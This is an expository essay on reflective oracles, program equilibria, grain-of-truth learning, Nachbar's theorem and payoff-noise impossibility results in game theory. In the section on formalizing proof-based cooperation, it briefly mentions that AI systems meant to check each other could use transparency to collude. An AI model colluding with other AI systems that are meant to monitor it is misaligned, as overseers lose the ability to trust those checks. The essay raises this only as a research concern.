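This proof gives no method for finding the tables. But for a finite set of queries, any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can find them, provided that the programs consult the oracle only about those queries and only a limited number of times. Fallenstein and colleagues convert n queries, with at most B calls per program, into a game with n(2B + 1) players whose equilibrium strategies give the answer probabilities. The self-contradicting program becomes a three-player game. The first player chooses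 between a fixed payoff of 1/2 and a payoff equal to the chance that the program returns 1. The second must match the first player's mixed strategy, and the third enforces this by playing a variant of Matching Pennies against the second.

### An agent that makes one query

Suppose an agent must choose between actions 0 and 1, and its utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let U₀ and U₁ be the expected utilities if its output were set to 0 or 1 and everything else in the world ran as usual. The agent cannot safely estimate them by simulating the world many times, since the world may contain other agents doing the same.

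Fallenstein and colleagues define a program E that runs the world once with each action to get the utilities u₀ and u₁, then returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. The agent submits the query (E, 1/2) to the oracle without running E itself, and takes the action the oracle returns.

Overall, E returns 1 with probability (U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2, which is greater than 1/2 exactly when U₁ is greater than U₀. The oracle must therefore answer 1 if U₁ is greater and 0 if U₀ is greater. If the two are equal, either action is optimal, so the agent always maximizes expected utility. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, and utility is the number of dollars divided by 20. E then returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, which is less than 1/2, so the agent takes action 0. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and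 so on.

There is no infinite regress, because any other such agent in the world also makes just one query and stops. If several of them play a game, each one's action is a best response to the actual probabilities of the others' actions, so they play a Nash equilibrium.

In Matching Pennies, let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads, which counts as action 1. The first player wins with probability s₂ by choosing heads and 1 − s₂ by choosing tails, so its program E₁ returns 1 with probability (s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1)/2 = s₂. The second player wins if the choices differ, so E₂ returns 1 with probability 1 − s₁. If s₂ were greater than 1/2, the oracle's answer would make the first player choose heads, so E₂ would never return 1 and s₂ would be 0. If s₂ were less than 1/2, the first player would choose tails and s₂ would be 1. Both cases are contradictory,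 so s₂ must be 1/2. The second player randomizes only if it is indifferent, so s₁ must also be 1/2.

All the randomness comes from the oracle's answers to tied queries, not from coins tossed by the agents. When E₁ runs the second player's program, it draws a fresh answer, which may differ from the one the second player gets in the real game. Each player can therefore know the probabilities of the other's moves but not which move the other will make, as if both had private coins.

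### Accurate odds, but not exact ones

A program can use the oracle to estimate the probability of any program's output, including its own. It first checks whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth.

The paradox does not return if M estimates its own probability of returning 1 in this way, then returns 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 if it is below. The first answer already determines which side of 1/2 the estimate will fall on, so M behaves exactly like the program that makes a single query and returns the opposite. The true probability is 1/2, and the first answer is a coin toss. Later answers can bring the estimate arbitrarily close to 1/2, but it stays on the side set by the first answer. M's estimate is therefore accurate, but its output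 depends on the direction of the error, which is random.

The same thing prevents contradictions in general. If a program makes a limited number of oracle calls, its probability of returning 1 is a polynomial in the oracle's answer probabilities, so it has no jumps. If M could read its exact probability x of returning 1, and return 1 when x is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise, no value of x would be correct, as with the authorities who impose distancing at a sharp threshold.

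*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses this argument to show that reflective oracles are not computable. If a deterministic program could calculate the oracle's answer probabilities even roughly, it could predict the oracle's answer about itself. The program's output is fixed, so the oracle's answer would have to be a definite 0 or 1, and a rough calculation is enough to tell those apart. The program could then do the opposite of what the oracle answered, which is a contradiction. A similar argument shows that no program can use an arbitrary reflective oracle to solve the halting problem.

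*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) points out that exact universal prediction remains impossible with ordinary randomization, whereas a reflective oracle changes the model of computation.

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits by mixing all hypotheses in a certain class, with more weight on those with shorter descriptions, as in AIXI. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why this class can contain its own best predictor if its programs use a reflective oracle, but not if they use a deterministic one, however powerful. Ordinary programs, and programs that use any fixed deterministic oracle, cannot compute the best predictor for their own class. A stronger oracle can compute it, but the programs that use the stronger oracle form a larger class, and they cannot compute the best predictor for that class either.

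Kusum uses this to solve a problem in prediction. Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the other bits follow no computable pattern. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule, although a normalized version learns it whether or not the whole sequence is computable, as long as the rule is. Kusum constructs a hypothesis that applies the rule where it can and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. Although this hypothesis depends on the predictor, it still belongs to the class that the predictor mixes. The predictor's total logarithmic loss can therefore exceed the hypothesis's by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the length of the rule's description. The two have the same loss on the unpredictable bits, and the hypothesis has no loss on the repeated bits, so the predictor's total loss on the repeated bits never exceeds that fixed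 amount.

### The oracle chooses the equilibrium

Suppose that M queries the oracle about whether M itself returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then returns the oracle's answer instead of the opposite. It is then consistent for the oracle to always answer 1, to always answer 0, or to give each answer half the time. So there are many reflective oracles, and they give different answers about some programs.

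When a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play. Suppose two friends each go to one of two cafés and gain only if they meet. They might both go to the first café, both go to the second, or each toss a fair coin and meet half the time. All three are Nash equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it, without any change to the agents' code.

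Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting "a commonly-known fixed point". This explains how the friends can have correct beliefs about each other, but only by assuming the coordination that real friends would have to achieve through talking, habit or luck. If each friend consulted a different reflective oracle and assumed the other was using it too, they could easily end up in different cafés.

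In other games, every reflective oracle leads to the same bad result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs used here, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, so both agents defect under every reflective oracle.

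The cause is the agents' decision rule, which compares the effects of their own actions and takes the other player's behaviour as given. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles for agents that also predict their own actions and treat their choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Two identical copies of such an agent can cooperate, because each expects the other to do whatever it does. Mutual prediction is therefore possible under either rule, and it does not settle which rule is rational.

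### A search that never announces its result

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* describes a search that converges to a reflective oracle, which shows that at least one such oracle is limit-computable. The existence proof had made reflective oracles look far from anything a computer could produce.

The search puts all queries in a list. At stage k, it considers tables that cover only the first k queries, with probabilities on a grid that gets finer as k grows. It runs each program in those queries for k steps, using the table to answer calls to the oracle, and checks whether the results already contradict the table. Each check takes finite time. If the table passes, the search tries to extend it to the next query. If no extension passes, the search goes back and changes an earlier choice.

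Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the search can return to it only finitely often. The search cannot run out of candidates, because a reflective oracle exists and suitably rounded versions of it pass every check. So each entry eventually stops changing, except as the grid is refined, and the entries converge to a reflective oracle.

For theorists, this result is surprisingly good. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* points out that nobody has shown an equally good result for ordinary AIXI, even though AIXI does not have to deal with agents as capable as itself.

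It is much less useful for a real machine, because nobody can tell in general when the current table is good enough to use. Stopping early may also keep the agents from coordinating. If the two friends run the same search but stop at different stages, they may have different tables and go to different cafés. An algorithm for Nash equilibria can handle a small collection of programs, but only if nobody brings in a program from outside.

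### Simulation that stops at random

A much simpler device is available if the players can submit programs that read each other's source code. This is called a program game, and its Nash equilibria are called program equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect". Each then gets 2, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. Several researchers discovered this equilibrium independently, beginning in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the general theory in 2004. The equilibrium is very fragile, since one extra space in either program turns cooperation into defection.

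A less restrictive program would simulate its opponent and copy its action, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this by having the program cooperate with a small probability ε without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, the program simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies the resulting action. This resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

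If both players submit this program, each simulation ends the chain with probability ε, so the chain contains 1/ε programs on average, counting the original. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20, and fewer than one chain in a hundred is longer than 100. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that called it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty, and the coin affects only how long they take.

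The coin also determines the probability of cooperation, which would otherwise be left to a reflective oracle. If x is the probability that each program cooperates, then x = ε + (1 − ε)x, and the only solution is x = 1. Without the coin, the equation is x = x, which every probability satisfies. Interviewing Oesterheld in *49* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan remarks that plain copying could work with a reflective oracle, but that this would depend on the oracle. With the coin, the programmers decide the outcome by choosing the default action. If they chose defection instead of cooperation, both programs would always defect.

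In Matching Pennies, random stopping comes close to the probabilities a reflective oracle would produce. Suppose each program chooses heads with probability ε and otherwise simulates the other, with the first copying the simulated choice and the second doing the opposite. The first then chooses heads with probability 1/(1 + (1 − ε)²). For ε = 0.1, the first program chooses heads about 55 percent of the time and the second about 50 percent. For ε = 0.01, both figures are within about half a percentage point of 50. A smaller ε gives a better approximation but takes longer to run.

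### Does it pay to deviate?

The pair of programs is an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Suppose one player submits Oesterheld's program, and the other submits a program that cooperates against it with probability c. The second program gets the same input in a simulation as in the real game, so it cooperates with the same probability in both. Oesterheld's program therefore cooperates with probability x = ε + (1 − ε)c.

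With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, compared with mutual defection. The deviating player therefore expects

1 + 2x − c = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c.

If ε is less than 1/2, the payoff increases with c, so always cooperating is best and gives a payoff of 2. At ε = 1/2, every c gives the same payoff, and when ε is larger, defecting is better. The programs are therefore in equilibrium exactly when ε is at most 1/2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 for payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, where cooperation is worth more.

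A small ε also limits how much an unconditional defector can gain. At ε = 0.1, the defector gets 1.2 on average and Oesterheld's program gets 0.9, compared with 1 each if both defect. At ε = 0.01, the defector gets only 1.02, but two copies of the program then need a chain of 100 simulations, on average, to cooperate.

Checking unconditional defection is not always enough, because a program that defects only occasionally can do better. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), a study of language models in program games, uses the traditional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With these payoffs and ε = 0.4, always defecting against Oesterheld's program earns only 2.6, less than the 3 from cooperating. But a program that defects one time in ten, using its own coin, earns about 3.01. Oesterheld's program usually sees it cooperate in the simulation and cooperates in return, so it usually gets 5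 when it defects. To rule out such deviations with these payoffs, ε must be at most 1/3.

### Proofs instead of coins

Programs can also cooperate robustly without randomness. One well-known program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other instead of falling into another infinite regress, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both copies cooperate. If S is provable, each copy finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates itself. The system can prove this conditional, so it can also prove S, and both copies cooperate. The argument still works if the programs search only for proofs up to some length, as long as the limit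 is high enough.

Random stopping is therefore not the only way to end the regress, but it has the advantage of requiring very little understanding of the opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, whereas one can simply run it. The disadvantage is that the chain of simulations gets longer as ε shrinks, which does not happen with proof-based programs. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a clever compiler could avoid most of this wasted computation by recognizing a familiar opponent and drawing the length of the chain directly.

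The two kinds of program can cooperate with each other. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld observes that if the proof-based program cooperates, his own program certainly does too, since it either cooperates by default or copies the proof-based program's move. By Löb's theorem, the proof-based program can then prove that his program cooperates, so it cooperates as well.

The coin can cause difficulties with a more cautious opponent, which also requires a proof that the other program would punish an unconditional defector. Oesterheld's program punishes defectors only with probability 1 − ε, so this opponent cooperates only if that probability is high enough to pass its test. The opponent uses this extra test to exploit programs that cooperate unconditionally. Oesterheld's program cooperates with such programs, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3.

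In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used Lean to check a version of the proof-based approach with limited proof lengths. They also studied programs that have only partial information about each other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. This is not always welcome, since AI systems that are supposed to check each other could use transparency to collude.

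### Three players and a shared coin

Random stopping does not extend easily to three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. This average is more than one for any ε below 1/2, so the simulations can multiply forever. The probability that they all stop is then ε/(1 − ε), which is about 5 percent for ε = 0.05.

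Simulating one randomly chosen opponent ensures that the program halts, but it may not reveal whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which all three players get 6 if they cooperate. The second player can get 11 by defecting alone, but only 5 if both of the others respond with punishment. Suppose the first player simulates the second and sees it defect. The first player cannot tell whether the second defected unprovoked or was punishing the third for defecting in a deeper simulation.

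Cooper and colleagues let all the programs read one shared sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats this count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. It then simulates all the programs in those rounds by giving them the same sequence with some numbers removed from the front. Each simulation therefore belongs to an earlier round than the program that started it, so the process must end.

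The method can require a lot of computation. With three players and ten earlier rounds, following the procedure literally takes about a million simulations. Most of these are repeats, though, so a program that stored its results would need only 30.

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem, a result that a great many outcomes can be equilibria, for programs with shared randomness. The programs can sustain any payoffs that some combination of strategies achieves, including coordinated strategies, provided each player gets more than the others could limit them to by punishment. For this to work, the programs treat any use of private randomness in a simulation as grounds for punishment.

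Without shared randomness, the theorem does not hold in general. Suppose Alice defects rarely, using a private coin to decide when, and the other two players can deter her only by punishing her together. Each of them simulates her with different random numbers, so one may see her defect while the other sees her cooperate, and neither simulation shows what she will actually do. The private randomness that protects a player from exploitation in Matching Pennies therefore protects Alice from punishment.

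Cooper and colleagues show that the folk theorem still holds without a shared coin if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in their three-player example. They also prove that, without shared randomness, programs that rely only on simulation cannot achieve the full theorem in every game. Exactly which equilibria such programs can reach is still open.

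Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about folk theorems, because many of the equilibria they allow are very bad for some of the players. Having more equilibria can also make it harder for players to settle on the same one. He suggests that revealing less about the programs may help. In related work on programs that learn only how similar they are to their opponents, he and his colleagues found conditions under which only good equilibria remain.

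## Learning to predict other learners: noise as remedy and as obstacle

Agents that share a reflective oracle already know one another's programs. Players without that knowledge have to learn how their opponents behave by watching them, while the opponents are learning too. Young writes in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* that here "the act of learning changes the object to be learned". Economists usually study this in repeated games, where the same players play one game repeatedly, see every past move, and care somewhat less about later rounds.

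### Beliefs with a grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the central positive result in 1993. In their model, each player starts with a prior over the opponent's strategies, where a strategy turns any history of play into probabilities for the next move. The players update their beliefs by Bayes's rule and always play a best response to them. Kalai and Lehrer assume that each prior gives positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy, a condition they call a grain of truth. Under this assumption, each player's forecasts become about as accurate as if the player knew the opponent's strategy, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

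The forecasts improve because a prior that gives the true strategy weight w assigns every sequence of moves at least w times its true probability. If w is one in a million, the player's total logarithmic loss over the infinite game is at most 20 bits more than that of someone who knows the strategy. Treating 20 predictable moves as coin tosses would also add 20 bits.

The forecasts only need to be right about what actually happens. *Belief Learning*, a survey of this literature, points out that a player may forever misjudge how the opponent would react to a move the player never makes.

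The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses of players who consider every strategy in the class possible. If a player's best response falls outside the class, that player follows a strategy the other players have ruled out.

Wyeth and colleagues describe a small class of strategies, from Kalai and Lehrer's work, that does contain its own best responses. Two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each believes that the other uses a "grim trigger", which cooperates up to some round, or forever, but switches to permanent defection as soon as anyone defects. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect forever, so it is best to do the same. Before that, a player only has to decide when to stop cooperating. A player who expects the other to stop after round 10, for example, does best to stop after round 9. Every best response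 is therefore another grim trigger, whatever the prior. But the class is tiny. The players consider it impossible, for instance, that an opponent would defect once in round 5 and then go back to cooperating.

### Nachbar's theorem

Matching Pennies is much harder. Suppose each player believes that the other chooses heads with a fixed but unknown probability, and initially finds every value of that probability equally likely. If the second player has chosen heads in six of ten rounds, the first estimates the chance of heads at 7/12, and so plays heads for certain. After other histories, the first player plays tails for certain. The second player reasons the same way, so neither chooses heads with a fixed probability, although each is sure that the other does. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, says it is as though each player were certain of being more sophisticated than the opponent.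 Allowing strategies that remember the last k rounds doesn't help, because the best response then needs a longer memory.

Nachbar proved that this happens in a large class of repeated games. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's moves when both use strategies from the class.
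- **Caution and symmetry:** the class also contains simple variations of its strategies, such as those that swap heads and tails, and each player can use counterparts of the other's strategies.
- **Purity:** for every strategy in the class that randomizes, the class contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some minimum probability, such as 0.1.
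- **Consistency:** each player has a best response, or very nearly a best response, in the class.

The proof is another diagonal argument. In Matching Pennies, the first player wins if the choices match. Let s be any deterministic strategy for the first player. By caution and symmetry, the second player has a strategy, which Nachbar calls the evil twin of s, that computes each move of s and chooses the opposite. If the players use these two strategies, learnability implies that the first player eventually foresees the second player's moves, and therefore foresees losing almost every round by continuing with s. Tossing a fair coin would win half the rounds, so s cannot be a best response to the first player's beliefs.

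Under purity, the impossibility result also covers randomizing strategies, even though no twin can reliably do the opposite of a coin toss. If a randomizing strategy is optimal, every action it takes with substantial probability must be nearly optimal, so its deterministic counterpart is nearly optimal too. But the counterpart has an evil twin, so it cannot be nearly optimal.

The theorem does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is best whatever the opponent does. An evil twin cannot make a player regret defecting, so the grim triggers can work.

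Letting strategies use ordinary coin flips does not avoid the theorem. Suppose the class contains every strategy that a program with a coin can compute. A deterministic program can calculate such a strategy's probability of heads to within 0.05, then choose heads if the estimate is at least 0.5 and tails otherwise. The original strategy always gives the chosen action a probability of at least 0.45, so purity holds. Nearly optimal play does not avoid the theorem either, because Nachbar's 2003 version covers players who randomize and only approximately optimize.

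Players may need less than learnability, though. Norman (2022) shows that play can converge to equilibrium if players can learn to predict optimal play, rather than every strategy in the class. This weaker condition is compatible with consistency in many of the games to which Nachbar's theorem applies, including coordination games like the one with the two friends choosing a café.

### A class that contains its own best responses

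Wyeth and colleagues keep the other conditions and give up purity. Their class contains every strategy that a program can compute using coin flips and a reflective oracle shared by all the players, including all ordinary computable strategies. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* used such an oracle earlier but, according to Wyeth and colleagues, did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

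The oracle assigns probabilities even to the choices of programs that run forever, so every program yields a strategy and one can list them all. A player can then predict an opponent's moves with a mixture that gives every strategy on the list positive weight. A program with the oracle can compute both this mixture and a best response to it, so the best response is also on the list, and the opponents gave it positive weight from the start.

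The class violates purity because one of its strategies has no deterministic counterpart of the kind purity requires. In round t, this strategy queries the oracle about whether the t-th program on the list would choose heads with probability greater than one half after the same history, then does the opposite of what the answer indicates. If that program is deterministic, the oracle's answer is certain, so the strategy has no chance of taking the same action as the program in that round. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each eventually takes an action that this strategy would never take.

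The method that worked for ordinary coins fails here because the estimates come from the oracle. A strategy's probability may lie exactly on the cutoff between heads and tails, wherever we put it. The oracle then answers at random, so the supposedly deterministic counterpart randomizes too.

With this class, Wyeth and colleagues can apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to any repeated game with known, computable payoffs. For any margin ε, play almost surely comes to look, to within ε, like an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by deviating, and stays that way. In Matching Pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads about half the time, even though a Bayesian never expects to gain by randomizing. The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes.

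Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind. The Alignment Forum post *fixed points in mortal population games* mentions infra-Bayesianism, in which agents have only partial models of their opponents, as another possible solution. An agent may then be able to use regularities in an opponent's play even if none of its hypotheses fully describes the opponent.

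### Unknown rules and Thompson sampling

Wyeth and colleagues also prove a convergence result for players who do not know the rules of the game, or even that other players exist. Bayesian players can fail in this setting because they may believe that trying something new is too dangerous.

Suppose an agent earns 0.5 points per round in its room and can leave through a door that locks behind it. It believes the next room gives 1 point per round with probability 0.4 and nothing with probability 0.6. It expects to earn 0.4 points per round on average if it leaves, so it stays. It never finds out what the next room gives, even though its forecasts about its own room are perfect. If the next room gives 1 point, the agent misses out on half a point per round forever.

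In a known repeated game, players may also avoid an action because they wrongly fear how others would react. Kalai and Lehrer showed that this does not prevent convergence. One can rewrite the opponents' strategies so that they would react as feared, without changing any move that actually occurs, and the observed play then fits an equilibrium of the same game. This does not work if the fear concerns the rules, because making it come true would mean changing the game.

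The remedy is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, then updates its beliefs and draws again. In the example, each draw has a 0.4 chance of selecting the hypothesis that the next room is good, so the agent leaves after two or three draws on average. The agent randomizes here to collect evidence it would otherwise avoid given its beliefs, not to hide anything from an opponent.

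Wyeth and colleagues prove that there are limit-computable Thompson sampling strategies that work in every computable game with several players. For any ε > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. The result also covers a single infinitely long game that is never repeated.

This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it compares the agent only with the best that anyone could do from its current position. If the next room gives no reward, the agent is stuck there but still meets the guarantee.

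### Payoff noise that prevents prediction

Noise can also create the problem. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, start with Matching Pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. They then add a small random amount to every payoff. These amounts are drawn from a continuous distribution once, before the first round. Each player knows only their own payoffs.

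Suppose the first player gets 1.003 if both choose heads and 1.002 if both choose tails. Choosing heads against tails gives −0.998, and choosing tails against heads gives −1.001. If the second player chooses heads with probability p, the first player is indifferent only when

1.003p − 0.998(1 − p) = −1.001p + 1.002(1 − p),

which gives p = 500/1001, or about 0.4995. If the first player's forecast is 0.4996 instead, a perfectly rational player chooses heads every time.

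When players care only about the current round, they randomize only if they are exactly indifferent between their actions. In Matching Pennies, if both players choose definite actions, one of them would gain by switching, so both can predict well only if at least one is randomizing. But forecasts depend only on the players' initial beliefs and the moves so far. After ten rounds there are 4^10, or about a million, possible histories, so there are at most about a million possible forecasts. Each forecast makes a player indifferent only if the payoffs satisfy an exact equation, which has probability zero when the payoffs come from a continuous distribution. The same is true in every round, so almost surely neither player ever randomizes, and in each round at least one player's forecast is badly wrong.

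Players who care about the future could use more complicated strategies, so Foster and Young need a longer proof. Suppose that both players predict well for a long stretch. Since one player's gain is nearly the other's loss, and each can get about zero by tossing a fair coin, neither can expect much more than zero. So neither can be nearly certain to choose a particular action in any of the next m rounds, because the other could then win that round and toss fair coins afterward. Both must therefore randomize in all m rounds, which means the first player must be indifferent between choosing heads m times in a row and choosing tails m times in a row. If m is large enough, raising both of the player's payoffs for heads always makes heads more attractive. At most one size of increase can therefore produce exact indifference, and that size again has probability zero.

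The theorem applies to all two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions, provided the disturbances are small enough. With probability 1, some player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. The players can have any initial beliefs and use any learning rule based on observed moves. Foster and Young also show that when the disturbances are normally distributed, the failure has positive probability in every finite game.

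If each player forecasts the other's next move from past frequencies and plays a best response, both choose heads about half the time in the long run, so an outside observer might not notice anything wrong. Yet in any given round, each player predicts close to even odds while the other will certainly choose one particular side.

### Harsanyi's purification

In Harsanyi's account of mixed equilibria, the same kind of private payoff noise makes players' choices look random to others, even though the players never randomize.

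Suppose each player in Matching Pennies gets a private bonus for choosing heads, drawn once between −0.01 and 0.01, and cares only about the current round. In the first round, players with a positive bonus choose heads and the rest choose tails, so heads and tails are equally likely. If the first player chooses heads, the second learns that the first player's bonus is between 0 and 0.01. In equilibrium, the dividing line for the next round moves to about 0.005, so the odds are again almost even. After ten rounds, the second player knows the bonus to within about a thousandth of its original range, but the first player's next move depends on the bonus's next binary digit. A bonus with infinitely many digits therefore works like an endless series of private coin tosses made in advance.

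Whether these players predict each other depends on the standard. Foster and Young compare a forecast of one half with what a player with this particular bonus is certain to do, so they count a large error. One can instead compare it, as *Belief Learning* explains, with the odds across all the bonuses the player might still have, and then it is correct. *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that the appropriate solution for games with private information is an equilibrium of beliefs rather than of the players' "true" strategies. This seems right if the question is whether players use their information well, since nothing they have observed would let them do better. But the original aim was to predict what opponents are about to do, and the players never learn this.

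### Are the disturbances realistic?

Wyeth and colleagues reply to Foster and Young that their own class is countable (its members can be numbered) and that each member has positive prior probability, so arbitrary real-valued disturbances cannot occur. They add that the oracle can produce exact ties, because the players' mixture includes programs that never halt, and the oracle can assign these programs probabilities that make heads and tails equal in value.

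Excluding arbitrary real numbers is reasonable for machines. A computer might store a payoff in 64 bits, and if each move reveals about one bit, an opponent will know the payoff after roughly 64 rounds. *Belief Learning* confirms that this restriction matters, because if the actual payoffs had positive probability from the start and the players learn to predict play, their actual strategies in Matching Pennies approach a fair coin toss. The restriction is not unique to reflective oracles. According to *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Kalai and Lehrer's own assumptions, in one formulation, imply that there are only countably many types of player.

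The players' behavior after the digits run out is harder to believe. They must now randomize with exactly the right probabilities, such as 500/1001, because otherwise one of them will prefer one action and stop randomizing. A reflective oracle can supply these exact values, but a program that approximates the oracle will be slightly off, and a perfectly rational player responds to a difference of one trillionth in expected payoff as decisively as to a difference of 1. So the reply is correct about the idealized players, but gives little reason to expect the same of machines that approximate them.

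Giving up exact optimization is a more practical solution. Suppose a player's probability of choosing heads rises smoothly with the advantage of heads over tails. With a forecast of 0.51 in ordinary Matching Pennies, heads is worth 0.04 more than tails. The player might choose heads 60 percent of the time instead of always, which lowers the average payoff by 0.016. Small errors in the forecast and small disturbances to the payoffs change behaviour only slightly, so players can predict each other. *Belief Learning* reports that when players forecast from past frequencies and optimize approximately in this way, play approaches an approximate equilibrium in every zero-sum game.

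Noise in the players' choices can therefore repair the damage from noise in their payoffs. This does not refute Nachbar's theorem, because the players' behavior converges while they still wrongly believe that their opponents choose each action with a fixed probability.

### Random search

Players can also search for an equilibrium at random, without a prior that contains the truth. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) study uncoupled learning processes, in which no player's moves depend on the other players' payoffs. They had shown in 2003 that deterministic uncoupled processes, running in continuous time under fixed rules, cannot always reach a Nash equilibrium, even if there is only one.

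Players who randomize can keep trying actions until they happen to reach an equilibrium. But as Hart and Mas-Colell note, no player can recognize an equilibrium alone, since that requires knowing whether the others are satisfied. Combining random experiments with some memory solves this problem. If the game has an equilibrium without mixed strategies, remembering two rounds is enough. Each player repeats their last action if no one changed actions between those rounds and their own action was a best response to the others. Otherwise they choose at random. Once an equilibrium has occurred twice in a row, everyone keeps playing it.

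This can take a very long time. If ten players with two actions each choose at random in a game with a single equilibrium, they play it on average once in 1,024 rounds, and twice in a row about once in a million rounds. Each additional player makes the wait for two in a row about four times as long. No learning rule is likely to be fast in every game, because computing an equilibrium can be hard even for someone who knows all the payoffs.

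Matching Pennies has no equilibrium in which each player always chooses the same action, so the players have to find the right probabilities. Foster and Young gave a method for this in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003). Each player adopts a hypothesis about how often the opponent chooses each action and plays a nearly optimal response to it. In the simplest version, as they later explained, the player tests this hypothesis against the opponent's frequencies over a fixed number of past rounds. A player whose hypothesis fails the test adopts a new one at random. If both hypotheses are about right, they tend to pass, and the players stay near equilibrium for a long time. Sometimes a good hypothesis fails by chance and the search starts again, but the players are within ε of an equilibrium at least 1 − ε of the time.

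These players know nothing in advance about each other's strategies or payoffs. They aren't consistent Bayesians, since a Bayesian would never discard a prior and draw a new one. Their ignorance also makes learning slow. If both players of Matching Pennies want to find the right probability to within about 0.01, a random pair of hypotheses is right only about once in several thousand attempts, and each test takes thousands of rounds to detect such a small difference. The search could easily take tens of millions of rounds.

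Foster and Young's *Regret testing* (2006) shows that players can come arbitrarily close to equilibrium in any finite two-player game without observing their opponent's actions. Yang and Wu's *Learning With Episodic Hypothesis Testing In General Games* (2025) studies a process in which players explore less when they are doing well, and proves that it favours some approximate equilibria over others.

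### Agents that predict themselves

The results so far treat a player's own strategy as separate from what the player is trying to predict. Wyeth and colleagues also consider Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them, and chooses the next action that looks best given those predictions. Earlier work on Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's own strategy was among its hypotheses but didn't give a class of hypotheses for which this is true, and reflective oracles provide one.

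*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further and gives the agent hypotheses about whole universes, each including the agent itself. The grain of truth condition then requires the agent to assign positive probability to the actual universe, including its own behaviour. The framework meets this condition with reflective oracles, while still allowing for every computable universe.

A prior that favours simplicity gives these agents a reason to treat their own choices as evidence about others. A universe with two copies of one program gets more weight than a universe with two unrelated programs of the same length, because it is simpler to describe. If the first program is 1,000 bits long, an unrelated second program takes another 1,000 bits to describe, whereas a copy takes only a few. There are about 2^1000 possible unrelated programs of that length, but each has a prior weight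 roughly 2^1000 times smaller than the copy's. The possibility that the other agent is a copy can therefore have a weight comparable to that of all these alternatives together.

Suppose the agent plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. It believes with probability s that the other agent will make the same choice it does, and otherwise expects the other's choice to be independent of its own. Cooperating raises its payoff by 1 in the first case and lowers it by 1 in the second, so it cooperates if s is greater than one half.

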